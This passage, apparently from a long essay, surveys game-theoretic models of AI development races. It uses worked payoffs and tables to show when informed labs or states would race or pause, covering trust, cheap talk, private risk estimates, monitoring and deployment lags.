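| What drives the labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
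|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to anything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

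Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and most of the racing figures are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. When he lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second and 44 percent on average.

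The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the externality alone would then make labs spend more than half their computing power on capability research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. The model is better evidence of how the two forces interact than of how large either one is.

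The model also suggests that one firm's restraint would achieve less than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize, and in some versions of the model they speed up. Gan likewise expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each company set its own speed.

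The labs would slow down even without a rule on speed if they immediately published everything they learned about building more capable models. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them forward together, so both forces would disappear. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real releases come late, leave things out, and reach foreign rivals.

In this model, labs can lose only their commercial stakes. If their leaders also counted their own lives, and this made the loss ten times as large, they would delay another month for a safety gain of about 0.8 points instead of 8.3. Labs require nearly the same gain, 0.75 points, when there is no contest, and the chance of catastrophe is then 12 percent. The size of the loss matters to these labs, unlike Tan's players, because each lab adds to the danger by speeding up.

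## The case that informed actors would stop only if they trusted each other

On a third view, developers and states that knew the danger would be in an assurance game. Each would prefer to stop if the others did, but would lack confidence that they would.

Katzke and Futerman reach this view by starting from the case for an American race to superintelligence. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous.

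One danger is war. Nuclear powers rely on the threat of retaliation for their safety, and a rival's superintelligence might take that threat away. An informed state would then have reason to attack its rival's project before it was finished, unless it could keep pace by stealing the research. Another danger is loss of control, which becomes more likely with the very rapid progress needed to gain such a military advantage. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

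In the illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore expects to do better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine.

Another example in the same paper requires far more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which the United States considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls it. A state that cares only about survival would build in this case, and would hold back only if it thought China was more than 90 percent likely to do the same. But the example counts only the danger of losing control. If the risks of war and a seizure of power at home raised the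 total danger of building to 50 percent, a 50 percent chance that China would hold back would be enough.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could rely on imperfect verification. Arms control often fails, they note, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. They expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres, which are visible from outside and which a state could keep separate from its military computers. They concede that this would change if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites or with much less computing power.

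They also suggest that two states might need little verification if each could show that it was reliably rational, because neither would then have a reason to break the agreement. This is less convincing, because a rational state will still race if it expects its rival to race, so a state can't predict what its rival will do just from knowing that it is rational.

### How much trust is enough

The example race game gives a figure for the trust required. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival pauses, and let the chance of catastrophe be $q$ whether one developer races or both do. Pausing is at least as good as racing when

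$$60p + 20(1-q)(1-p) \ \ge\ 100(1-q)p + 60(1-q)(1-p),$$

which simplifies to

$$p \ge \frac{2(1-q)}{3q}.$$

| Chance of catastrophe, $q$ | Chance of a pause by the rival that makes pausing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.57 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% |

At a risk of 0.5, a developer needs a two in three chance that its rival will pause before it should pause too, as before. At 0.7, a two in seven chance is enough, so the developer should pause even if it expects the rival will probably race. If the rival is equally likely to race or pause, the two actions are equally good at a risk of 4/7, or about 0.57. Racing is risk-dominant below that level and pausing above it.

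Knowing that the risk is higher makes a pause easier to reach, but actors still need some trust in each other at any risk below 100%. Learning that the risk is lower can therefore end a pause, even if the game remains an assurance game. If two developers each think the other is as likely to pause as to race, both will pause at a risk of 70%, but both will race if they learn that the risk is only 50%.

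The size of the danger is not the only thing that determines how much trust developers need. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five factors that make cooperation between developers easier. One is high trust itself. The other four correspond to the four payoffs in the example race game, and at a risk of 0.5, improving any one of them by 10 lowers the required trust from two thirds to a half:

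- Shared upside means that cooperation is worth more to both. Here a joint pause would pay 70 instead of 60.
- Low exposure means that a developer loses less by cooperating alone. Pausing alone would pay 20 instead of 10.
- Low advantage means that a developer gains less by exploiting another's restraint. Racing alone would pay 40 instead of 50.
- Shared downside means that both do badly if neither cooperates. A joint race would pay 20 instead of 30.

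If all four changed together, pausing would be no worse than racing, even against a rival that was certain to race, and the developers would not need to trust each other.

Askell and colleagues think that informing people would help with several of these factors. The misconceptions they want to correct include an unwarranted focus on relative rather than absolute gains, and the beliefs that developers can safely ignore safety risks and that developers' interests conflict more than they really do. They also call for common knowledge that others understand all this, which they connect with trust. A developer that knows the danger still has good reason to race if it suspects that its rival doesn't know.

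### Confirmations that are never enough

If two governments have common knowledge that they are in an assurance game, rational leaders should be able to settle on the better outcome, perhaps after talking. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) accept this in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, which supports Katzke and Futerman's hope. But common knowledge is hard to achieve, and coordination can fail even when actors come very close to it.

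The best-known demonstration is Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Two players need to coordinate, but only one learns which of two games they are playing. In a version for the example race game, the chance of catastrophe is either 0.1, which makes racing dominant, or 0.5, which allows a joint pause. The 0.1 case has a probability of 51 percent, a figure taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

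Only A learns the true risk. If it is 0.5, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's computer, which sends back a confirmation. A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing, which happens to each message with a probability of 1 percent. Each developer can see how many messages its own computer has sent. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If the risk is 0.1, A races, because racing is dominant.
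2. If B receives nothing, the risk is almost certainly 0.1. The alternative is that A's first message went missing, which has a probability of only about half a percent. B therefore races.
3. Suppose A knows that the risk is 0.5 but has received no reply to its first message. Either that message went missing or B's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, since B could reply only if the message arrived, and in that case B races. A must put the chance of a pause by B at just under a half, but it needs two thirds. A races.
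4. Suppose B has received the first message and replied, but has heard nothing since. It is slightly more likely that B's reply went missing than that A's next message did. If the reply went missing, A races, as the previous step showed. So B races too.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. On average, 99 messages arrive before one goes missing. By then both developers know that the risk is 0.5, know that the other knows it, and know dozens of further statements of the same kind, but they still race.

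The result depends on racing being risk-dominant. If the high risk were 0.7 instead of 0.5, A would need only a two in seven chance that B will pause. A's estimate of just under a half would be enough, and both could pause as soon as the first message arrived. A greater known danger can help in this way too, although a joint race would still be an equilibrium.

*Faulty Communication*, a later study of the game, finds that the problem persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A different form of communication can avoid it. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way instead of leaving one to inform the other. If a mediator told A and B separately that the risk was 0.5, and each message had a 1 percent chance of going missing, a developer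 that received its message would be 99 percent sure that the other had too. Each could then pause after a single message, as long as fewer than one message in three went missing.

Few people reason through dozens of steps about what others know, so the electronic mail game poorly predicts how two laboratory heads would behave. It is more useful as evidence that one announcement that reaches everybody can build more trust than a long private exchange of assurances.

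### Slightly different estimates

Two developers that study the same danger will probably not reach exactly the same estimate of it. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) examined games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. According to Baliga and Sjöström's summary, under certain conditions each player chooses the risk-dominant action in the game it sees.

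Suppose that each developer's estimate of the risk is within 0.01 of the truth and that, before making it, each developer thought all levels of risk about equally likely. A developer whose estimate is below 0.39 knows that the true risk is below 0.4, so it races. If a developer's estimate is right at the edge of the range in which everyone races, its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so the chance that the rival pauses is at most a half. Near 0.4, a developer pauses only if it is almost certain that its rival will too, so the developer at the edge also races. This moves the edge up, and the same argument applies at each new edge until 0.57, where an even chance that the rival pauses is enough for a developer to pause.

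Two developers that both estimate the risk at 0.5 therefore race. Each knows that the true figure is between 0.49 and 0.51, and that a joint pause would be better for both. But A has to allow that B's estimate may be 0.48, in which case B would have to allow that A's may be 0.46. Six such steps lead to 0.38, where racing is dominant. More precise measurement doesn't help, because it only makes the steps smaller and more numerous.

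When the risk is above 0.57 in the example race game, the private errors no longer rule out a joint pause. They don't guarantee one either, because racing is still the best reply to racing. If pausing became dominant at some higher level of risk, the argument would also work downwards from that level, and pausing would be the only outcome above 0.57.

A public estimate of the risk can make a joint pause possible when more accurate private estimates cannot. Baliga and Sjöström mention later research in which a sufficiently precise public signal makes both equilibria possible again. In the example, a joint pause would be possible if both developers accepted a published assessment of 0.5.

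### Fear of being the only one to pause

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) uses the same method to study armed conflict. Two groups decide in each period whether to keep the peace or attack, and each has a very good but private estimate of what peace is worth. The model separates two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a group that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is the gain from attacking, rather than staying peaceful, when the other group attacks.

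If both groups know all the payoffs exactly, only the predatory motive determines whether peace can last. Once they have slight private doubts, the preemptive motive matters too. For evenly matched groups, peace can then last only if the predatory and preemptive gains sum to less than zero. In the example race game at a risk of 0.5, the predatory gain is $50 - 60 = -10$ and the preemptive gain is $30 - 10 = 20$. They sum to $10$, so a joint pause fails even though neither developer wants to exploit it. At a risk of 0.7, the gains are $-30$ and $12$, which sum to $-18$, so the pause can hold.

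Peace is therefore always harder to sustain in this model when the groups have private doubts. With complete information, more destructive weapons always favour peace, because they make war worse for an attacker. When the groups have private doubts, such weapons also make a surprise attack worse for its victim, which gives each side more reason to strike first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that moderately destructive weapons can make peace less stable, while extremely destructive ones usually deter attacks.

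An AI race has a comparable distinction between a catastrophe that ruins everyone and a defeat that ruins only the loser. In the example race game, a greater chance of catastrophe reduces both motives. But suppose losing is worth 0 instead of 20, so that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, a view Katzke and Futerman attribute to states that put survival first. A joint pause is still an equilibrium once the risk reaches 0.4, but the risk at which pausing becomes risk-dominant rises from 0.57 to 0.6. Warnings that the winner will dominate everyone else can therefore make a pause harder to reach, even among actors with no wish to dominate anyone.

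With complete information, a promise of outside help for the victim of an attack encourages war by making it less painful, unless the help is immediate. With private doubts, the same promise can favour peace because it reduces the need to strike first. A guarantee that a developer left behind would share in the winner's gains might work in the same way. It would lower what Askell and colleagues call the "exposure" of anyone who paused alone, but it would also make losing a race less harmful.

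Peace may also last between unequal sides where two equals would fight, because the stronger side has little to fear from an attack and the weaker side would gain little by attacking first. The weaker side must still be strong enough to deter an attack.

### A small chance of a hostile rival

So far, both developers would pause if each could be sure the other would too. Baliga and Sjöström add a small chance that the other side would arm regardless of what its rival did. In their model, two governments decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. A government gains a small advantage $\mu$ if it builds alone, loses $d$ if only its rival builds, and gets 0 if neither builds. A government whose cost is below $\mu$ always builds, and every other government would prefer that neither did.

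If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with $\mu = 0.1$ and $d = 12$, only 1 percent of governments are hostile, meaning they always build. But a government with a cost slightly above 0.1 would build to protect itself from that 1 percent, which brings the share that builds to about 2.2 percent. Governments with somewhat higher costs now face a greater threat, so they build too, and the share rises to 3.6 percent, then 5.3, then 7.3, reaching 100 percent in fewer than twenty steps. In the only equilibrium, every government builds, even though 98 percent of pairs contain no hostile government.

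Rare hostility causes this only if, at each stage, enough governments need just a little more fear to start building. Let $F(c)$ be the share of governments with a cost below $c$. Fear spreads to every government, however small $\mu$ is, when $F(c)\,d$ is at least $c$ at every cost $c$. If 1 percent of governments were hostile and all the others had a cost of about 5, this condition would fail and the others could refrain from building.

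The example race game at a risk of 0.5 resembles this second case. If all developers except a rare hostile one have the same payoffs and know this, a 1 percent chance of meeting the hostile one does little to discourage pausing, because pausing makes sense for a developer as long as its rival has at least a two in three chance of pausing too. Wide uncertainty about what rivals want is more dangerous than a small, known chance of facing a hostile one.

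Agreeing on the chance of catastrophe doesn't remove such uncertainty, but the actors don't need complete openness to stop the fear from spreading. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, it is enough for one side's peaceful preferences to become common knowledge. Its rival then has little reason to arm, and the peaceful side has to worry only about the small chance that its rival is hostile.

### What a promise to pause is worth

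Actors can try to remedy mistrust by talking. But an arms treaty without an enforcer is little more than what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements are believable. Suppose an employer can offer an applicant a demanding job or an easy one. If the applicant would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the employer learns nothing when she says her ability is high.

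The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate in an assurance game resembles the second applicant's claim. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out the objection. In Aumann's game, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both are cautious. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the cautious player gets 8. Each player wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so each will promise to cooperate whether or not it means it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

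The objection applies to a promise to pause. In the example race game at a risk of 0.5, persuading B to pause raises A's payoff from 10 to 60 if A also pauses, and from 30 to 50 if A races. A sincere developer and a deceitful one would therefore make the same promise, so B learns nothing from it.

In an assurance game, a developer that expects others to believe its promise to pause has a reason to keep it. If A thinks that B will pause, A gets 60 by pausing and 50 by racing. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes a disagreement over when such promises should be believed. The economist Joseph Farrell held that people should believe a statement of intent if it is self-committing, meaning that the speaker will want to carry it out if others believe it. Aumann held that it must also be self-signalling, meaning that the speaker would want others to believe it only if it were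 true. A promise to pause in an assurance game is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a developer that planned to race would still want its rival to believe the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma with a risk of 0.1, the promise is neither, since a developer whose rival believes it gets 90 by racing and 60 by pausing.

Farrell also thought timing mattered. If a developer decides what to do before it speaks, Aumann's criticism is compelling, because the promise can only be an attempt to influence the other side. If it speaks first and decides afterwards, both sides may treat the promise as settling which equilibrium they are in. A pledge made before a developer has committed to a large training run might therefore be more credible than one made during the run.

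Theorists have not settled the matter. Charness recounts that John Harsanyi at first gave weight to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but later wrote that Aumann's arguments had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone. In laboratory tests, Charness found that promises helped greatly, while *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found partial support for Aumann.

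Baliga and Sjöström offer a different reply. In their model, every government wants the other side to disarm, so Aumann's objection applies. Peaceful governments cannot simply identify themselves in equilibrium, because a hostile government would make the same peaceful statement. But governments differ in how much they want to know what the other will do, so talk can carry some information.

In the equilibrium they construct, ordinary governments, whose cost of building is fairly high, send a conciliatory message. So do the most hostile governments, who hope to catch their rivals unarmed. Those in between, who most want to match the other side's action, send an aggressive message. If both governments send aggressive messages, neither builds, since each has revealed that it is not among the most hostile. If one sends an aggressive message and the other a conciliatory one, both build. If both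 send conciliatory messages, ordinary governments refrain and the most hostile ones build. When the most hostile governments are rare enough, exchanging these messages lowers the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

Cheap talk can avert an arms race, but hostile governments sometimes use it to deceive peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström show that no system of cheap talk can prevent this deception without making the arms race certain again. Their historical example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. Britain thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking, but he signed without intending to comply. In an AI race, a deceived developer might never recover, so it may want evidence that a hostile rival would find hard to fake. Baliga and Sjöström's model also has worse equilibria, including one in which talk prevents an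 arms race only about half the time and another in which everyone ignores what the others say.

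## What changes when rivals can see each other's progress

A developer that can see its rival's progress has less need to rely on the rival's promises. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. But even if two developers agree about the danger, each may still not know how close the other is to finishing or whether it has really slowed down.

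It seems obvious that showing them would help. In several models it makes the race more dangerous.

### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

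A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. A larger $\mu$ means that capability matters more and a team can gain less by skipping precautions.

Every team knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates. Armstrong and colleagues change only what the teams know about capability. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of catastrophe:

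| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the second row, a team doesn't know even its own capability, so it can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Lowering its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but also adds a point of danger in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is no larger than the loss, so both teams choose complete safety.

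A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If it knows both teams' capabilities, the risk it takes depends on the gap between them. If the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the other team can win only by setting its safety level more than $\Delta$ below the leader's level $s$. It would then get less than $s-\Delta$, compared with $(1-e)s$ if it let the leader win. The other team gains nothing by undercutting once $s$ is down to $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if $\Delta/e$ is above 1. When the enmity $e$ is 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 sets its safety level at 0.1 and wins with a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

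This explains why full information is usually the most dangerous case when capability matters a lot. If each team knows only its own capability, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. With full information, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. The third row is an exception because, at an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough to allow complete safety, and a leader that can see its lead can act on it.

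Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize would cut the effective enmity from 1 to 0.5. In the table, that lowers the risk with full information from 42 to 23 percent when $\mu$ is 2. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw from the pledge, even when they learn they are ahead.

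The harmful effect of information depends on some strong assumptions. The highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. The information covers only how strong a rival is. Teams choose their safety levels once, without seeing what the others choose, so no team can respond to another's caution by being more careful itself.

### Luck and laggards

Adding luck changes the result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same set-up for two states but make the outcome uncertain. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, it wins with probability

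$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ is the race's decisiveness. When $m$ is 0, luck alone decides the winner, and as $m$ grows, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues. If two states are evenly matched and one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 percent when $m$ is 1, but to 73 percent when $m$ is 10.

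When capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They mention Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about Germany's progress might have removed his reason to help.

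They expect a race to be more decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and less decisive when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works. Publishing each developer's capabilities could therefore be dangerous if superintelligence mainly requires scaling up known methods, but would probably help if it requires unpredictable breakthroughs.

In this model, the race also becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Each state would then like the other to be the one taking precautions. Earlier models gave a more hopeful result, in which the extra danger from a second racer made pausing more attractive. The results differ because states in this model can choose how carefully to race but can't decline to race.

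A known gap can also be more dangerous than a tie. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states learn about a risky technology over time, and each knows how far the other has got. In each period they can wait to learn more, deploy a relatively safe version, or deploy a more powerful version that they understand less well. A capable laggard that dreads losing may deploy a dangerous version because it has no other way to win. In that case, the risk falls if it catches up. But if enmity is moderate or the laggard is very far behind, it doesn't deploy a dangerous version, and the risk rises if it catches up.

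Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can also backfire. Suppose the most powerful version has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so nobody deploys it. If research lowers the chance to 20 percent, a state may decide the risk is worth taking and deploy it, which raises the actual risk from 0 to 20 percent. Once states are willing to deploy that version anyway, further improvements do reduce the risk. States reach that point sooner when enmity is high.

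### When stopping is permanent

Seeing that a rival has stopped is different from seeing how advanced its technology is. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. The risk of a catastrophe depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and lasts only while a firm is still advancing it. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

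Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both are rational and know it. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race then goes no further than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen at its current level. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and no longer has a reason to continue. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and both would rather do so than go on. The race also never ends before the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything.

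Even with perfect monitoring, firms can develop AI further than they would like. Suppose development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent. The two limits then coincide, and the firms stop when the hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time) reaches 0.5 a year. If they could agree on when to stop, they would choose 0.25, because each firm's profits grow at only 25 percent a year when both advance. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, competition makes them continue for an extra year, which raises the total chance of catastrophe from 19 to 44 percent.

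A firm may also be slow to notice that its rival has stopped. Until it notices, the rival loses ground and is still exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same effects on profits, a constant hazard rate of 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent. If time is measured in years, racing forever can be an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeds 15 years. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

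A 15-year delay is very generous, but it assumes that each firm is certain its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be of a kind that never stops, whatever it sees. In the same example, measured in years of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10 and a joint race 1.18. Stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74. The firms' choice resembles the assurance game, with so much to gain from stopping together that even a small amount of trust can be enough. If news takes two years to arrive on average, there are three zones:

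- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in catastrophe.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may all stop immediately, or none may ever stop.
- Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise be likely to keep racing. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. At 50 percent trust, that chance is at most about 4 percent.

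Faster news does not always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The table gives the value of four plans, calculated from the model's formulas. In the first two, a rational rival stops on an agreed date. In the third, the rival stops only after learning that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Both race forever |
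|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If each firm takes three years to learn whether its rival has stopped, both do better to stop on the agreed date, because a firm that waits for confirmation keeps creating danger long after a rational rival has stopped. If it takes a year, each firm prefers to wait and see whether the other has stopped, so the agreement to stop on that date fails. Neither wants to stop first either, so they race until catastrophe. If it takes three months, the agreement still fails, but stopping first is now better than racing forever, because a rational rival will soon follow. An endless race between two rational firms is then no longer certain, though the upper limit on its probability is still 56 percent.

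At this level of trust, cutting the delay in news about rivals from about 2.3 years to anything longer than 7 months does harm. The precise figures come from an invented example, but the general problem is plausible because monitoring that lets developers check whether a rival has stopped also gives each of them a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that continues after development stops. In that case, the rate at which the danger is growing restrains firms. Suppose each further year of development would permanently add 0.1 to the hazard rate, profits grow at 50 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. A firm would stop if the existing hazard rate was 0.1 but continue if it was 0.3, because firms that already live with a severe risk have less future profit to protect. Learning that the existing danger is greater than they thought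 could therefore make firms race for longer.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, stopping is no longer permanent, and the danger continues for as long as the frontier is ahead of safety research. A firm can race at full speed, pause, or "pace", meaning that it keeps its technology level with safety. Four quantities determine which of these can last:

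- $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development.
- $\alpha$ is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability.
- $\beta$ is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows.
- The effective hazard is a single constant hazard rate that makes racing forever worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. It applies to a race that starts level with safety.

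Profits grow at the rate $\alpha-\beta$ if both firms race and at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$ if both pace. When both pace, however, they face no danger. Racing together adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to the growth rate. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the effective hazard is below this cutoff, firms starting level with each other and with safety won't pace forever.

If a firm's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not it slows down, so a firm that slows down gives up the full $(1-g)\alpha$ in growth. The cutoff for the effective hazard is therefore higher. Above it, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

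With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=1/2$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so an effective hazard of 0.9 supports both pacing and racing. At a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level with safety each get 0.4 by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing together, relative to their initial rate of profit. Suppose instead that one firm is level with safety and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader slows until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396. It would get 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. If the rival would slow down after catching up, slowing would give the leader about 0.37.

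Whether firms pause also depends on how far the technology has already gone. Pausing doesn't remove the danger from existing capabilities, so firms that are far ahead of safety remain exposed to it until safety catches up. If the hazard rate is 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, two evenly matched firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it takes longer, they race even in the equilibrium that favours restraint. A pause that would have worked early may therefore fail if the firms learn of the danger, or agree on it, too late.

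### Hidden models and deployment lags

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, AI companies have internal models that outsiders can't observe. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag $L$ between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival doesn't know about the capability, and it creates no profit or danger.

When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race if the other does. The lag weakens this threat because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead if both then race. Pacing can therefore last only if the lag is below a critical length.

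With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, the critical lag is about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a racing firm to more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. With a hazard of 0.6, the critical lag is about 0.09. Restraint can therefore survive more secrecy when the known danger is greater, because a firm that cheats has more to lose from the race that follows.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment. In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could make it harder because each firm doubted that its rival was rational and couldn't reverse its own decision to stop. Here, both firms are known to be rational, and each can speed up again if the other cheats. Evaluators would therefore be most useful if developers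 could resume work and had some confidence in one another's motives. But a joint race remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so evaluators can't bring about restraint by themselves. Checking whether states have kept an agreement raises further problems.

### The three answers in one model

The two cutoffs separate the three answers to the question of whether informed actors would still race:

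| Effective hazard | Range in the example | What firms that start level with safety can sustain | Corresponding answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | They would race anyway |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing | They would stop only if they trusted each other |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times | They would stop |

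In Fudenberg and Koh's model, "stopping" means keeping pace with safety, and firms lose only their profits in a catastrophe. They note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether firms would race. Suppose they all put the hazard at a constant 0.4. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, the firms in the example race. If it moves at nine tenths of that speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms would stop. A larger $\alpha$, meaning more profit from each advance, raises both cutoffs and favours racing. A larger $\beta$ lowers only the first cutoff, because firms that do each other more harm by advancing gain more from slowing down together. This widens the range between the cutoffs, where trust matters. Monitoring makes a difference to pacing only in that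 range, because pacing can't hold below it however short the lag, and can hold above it however long the lag.

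## When actors agree on the risk but want different things

Two developers may trust each other, see each other's progress and agree on the chance of catastrophe. One may still want to race and the other to pause if they disagree about how bad it would be to lose the race or to wait another twenty years.

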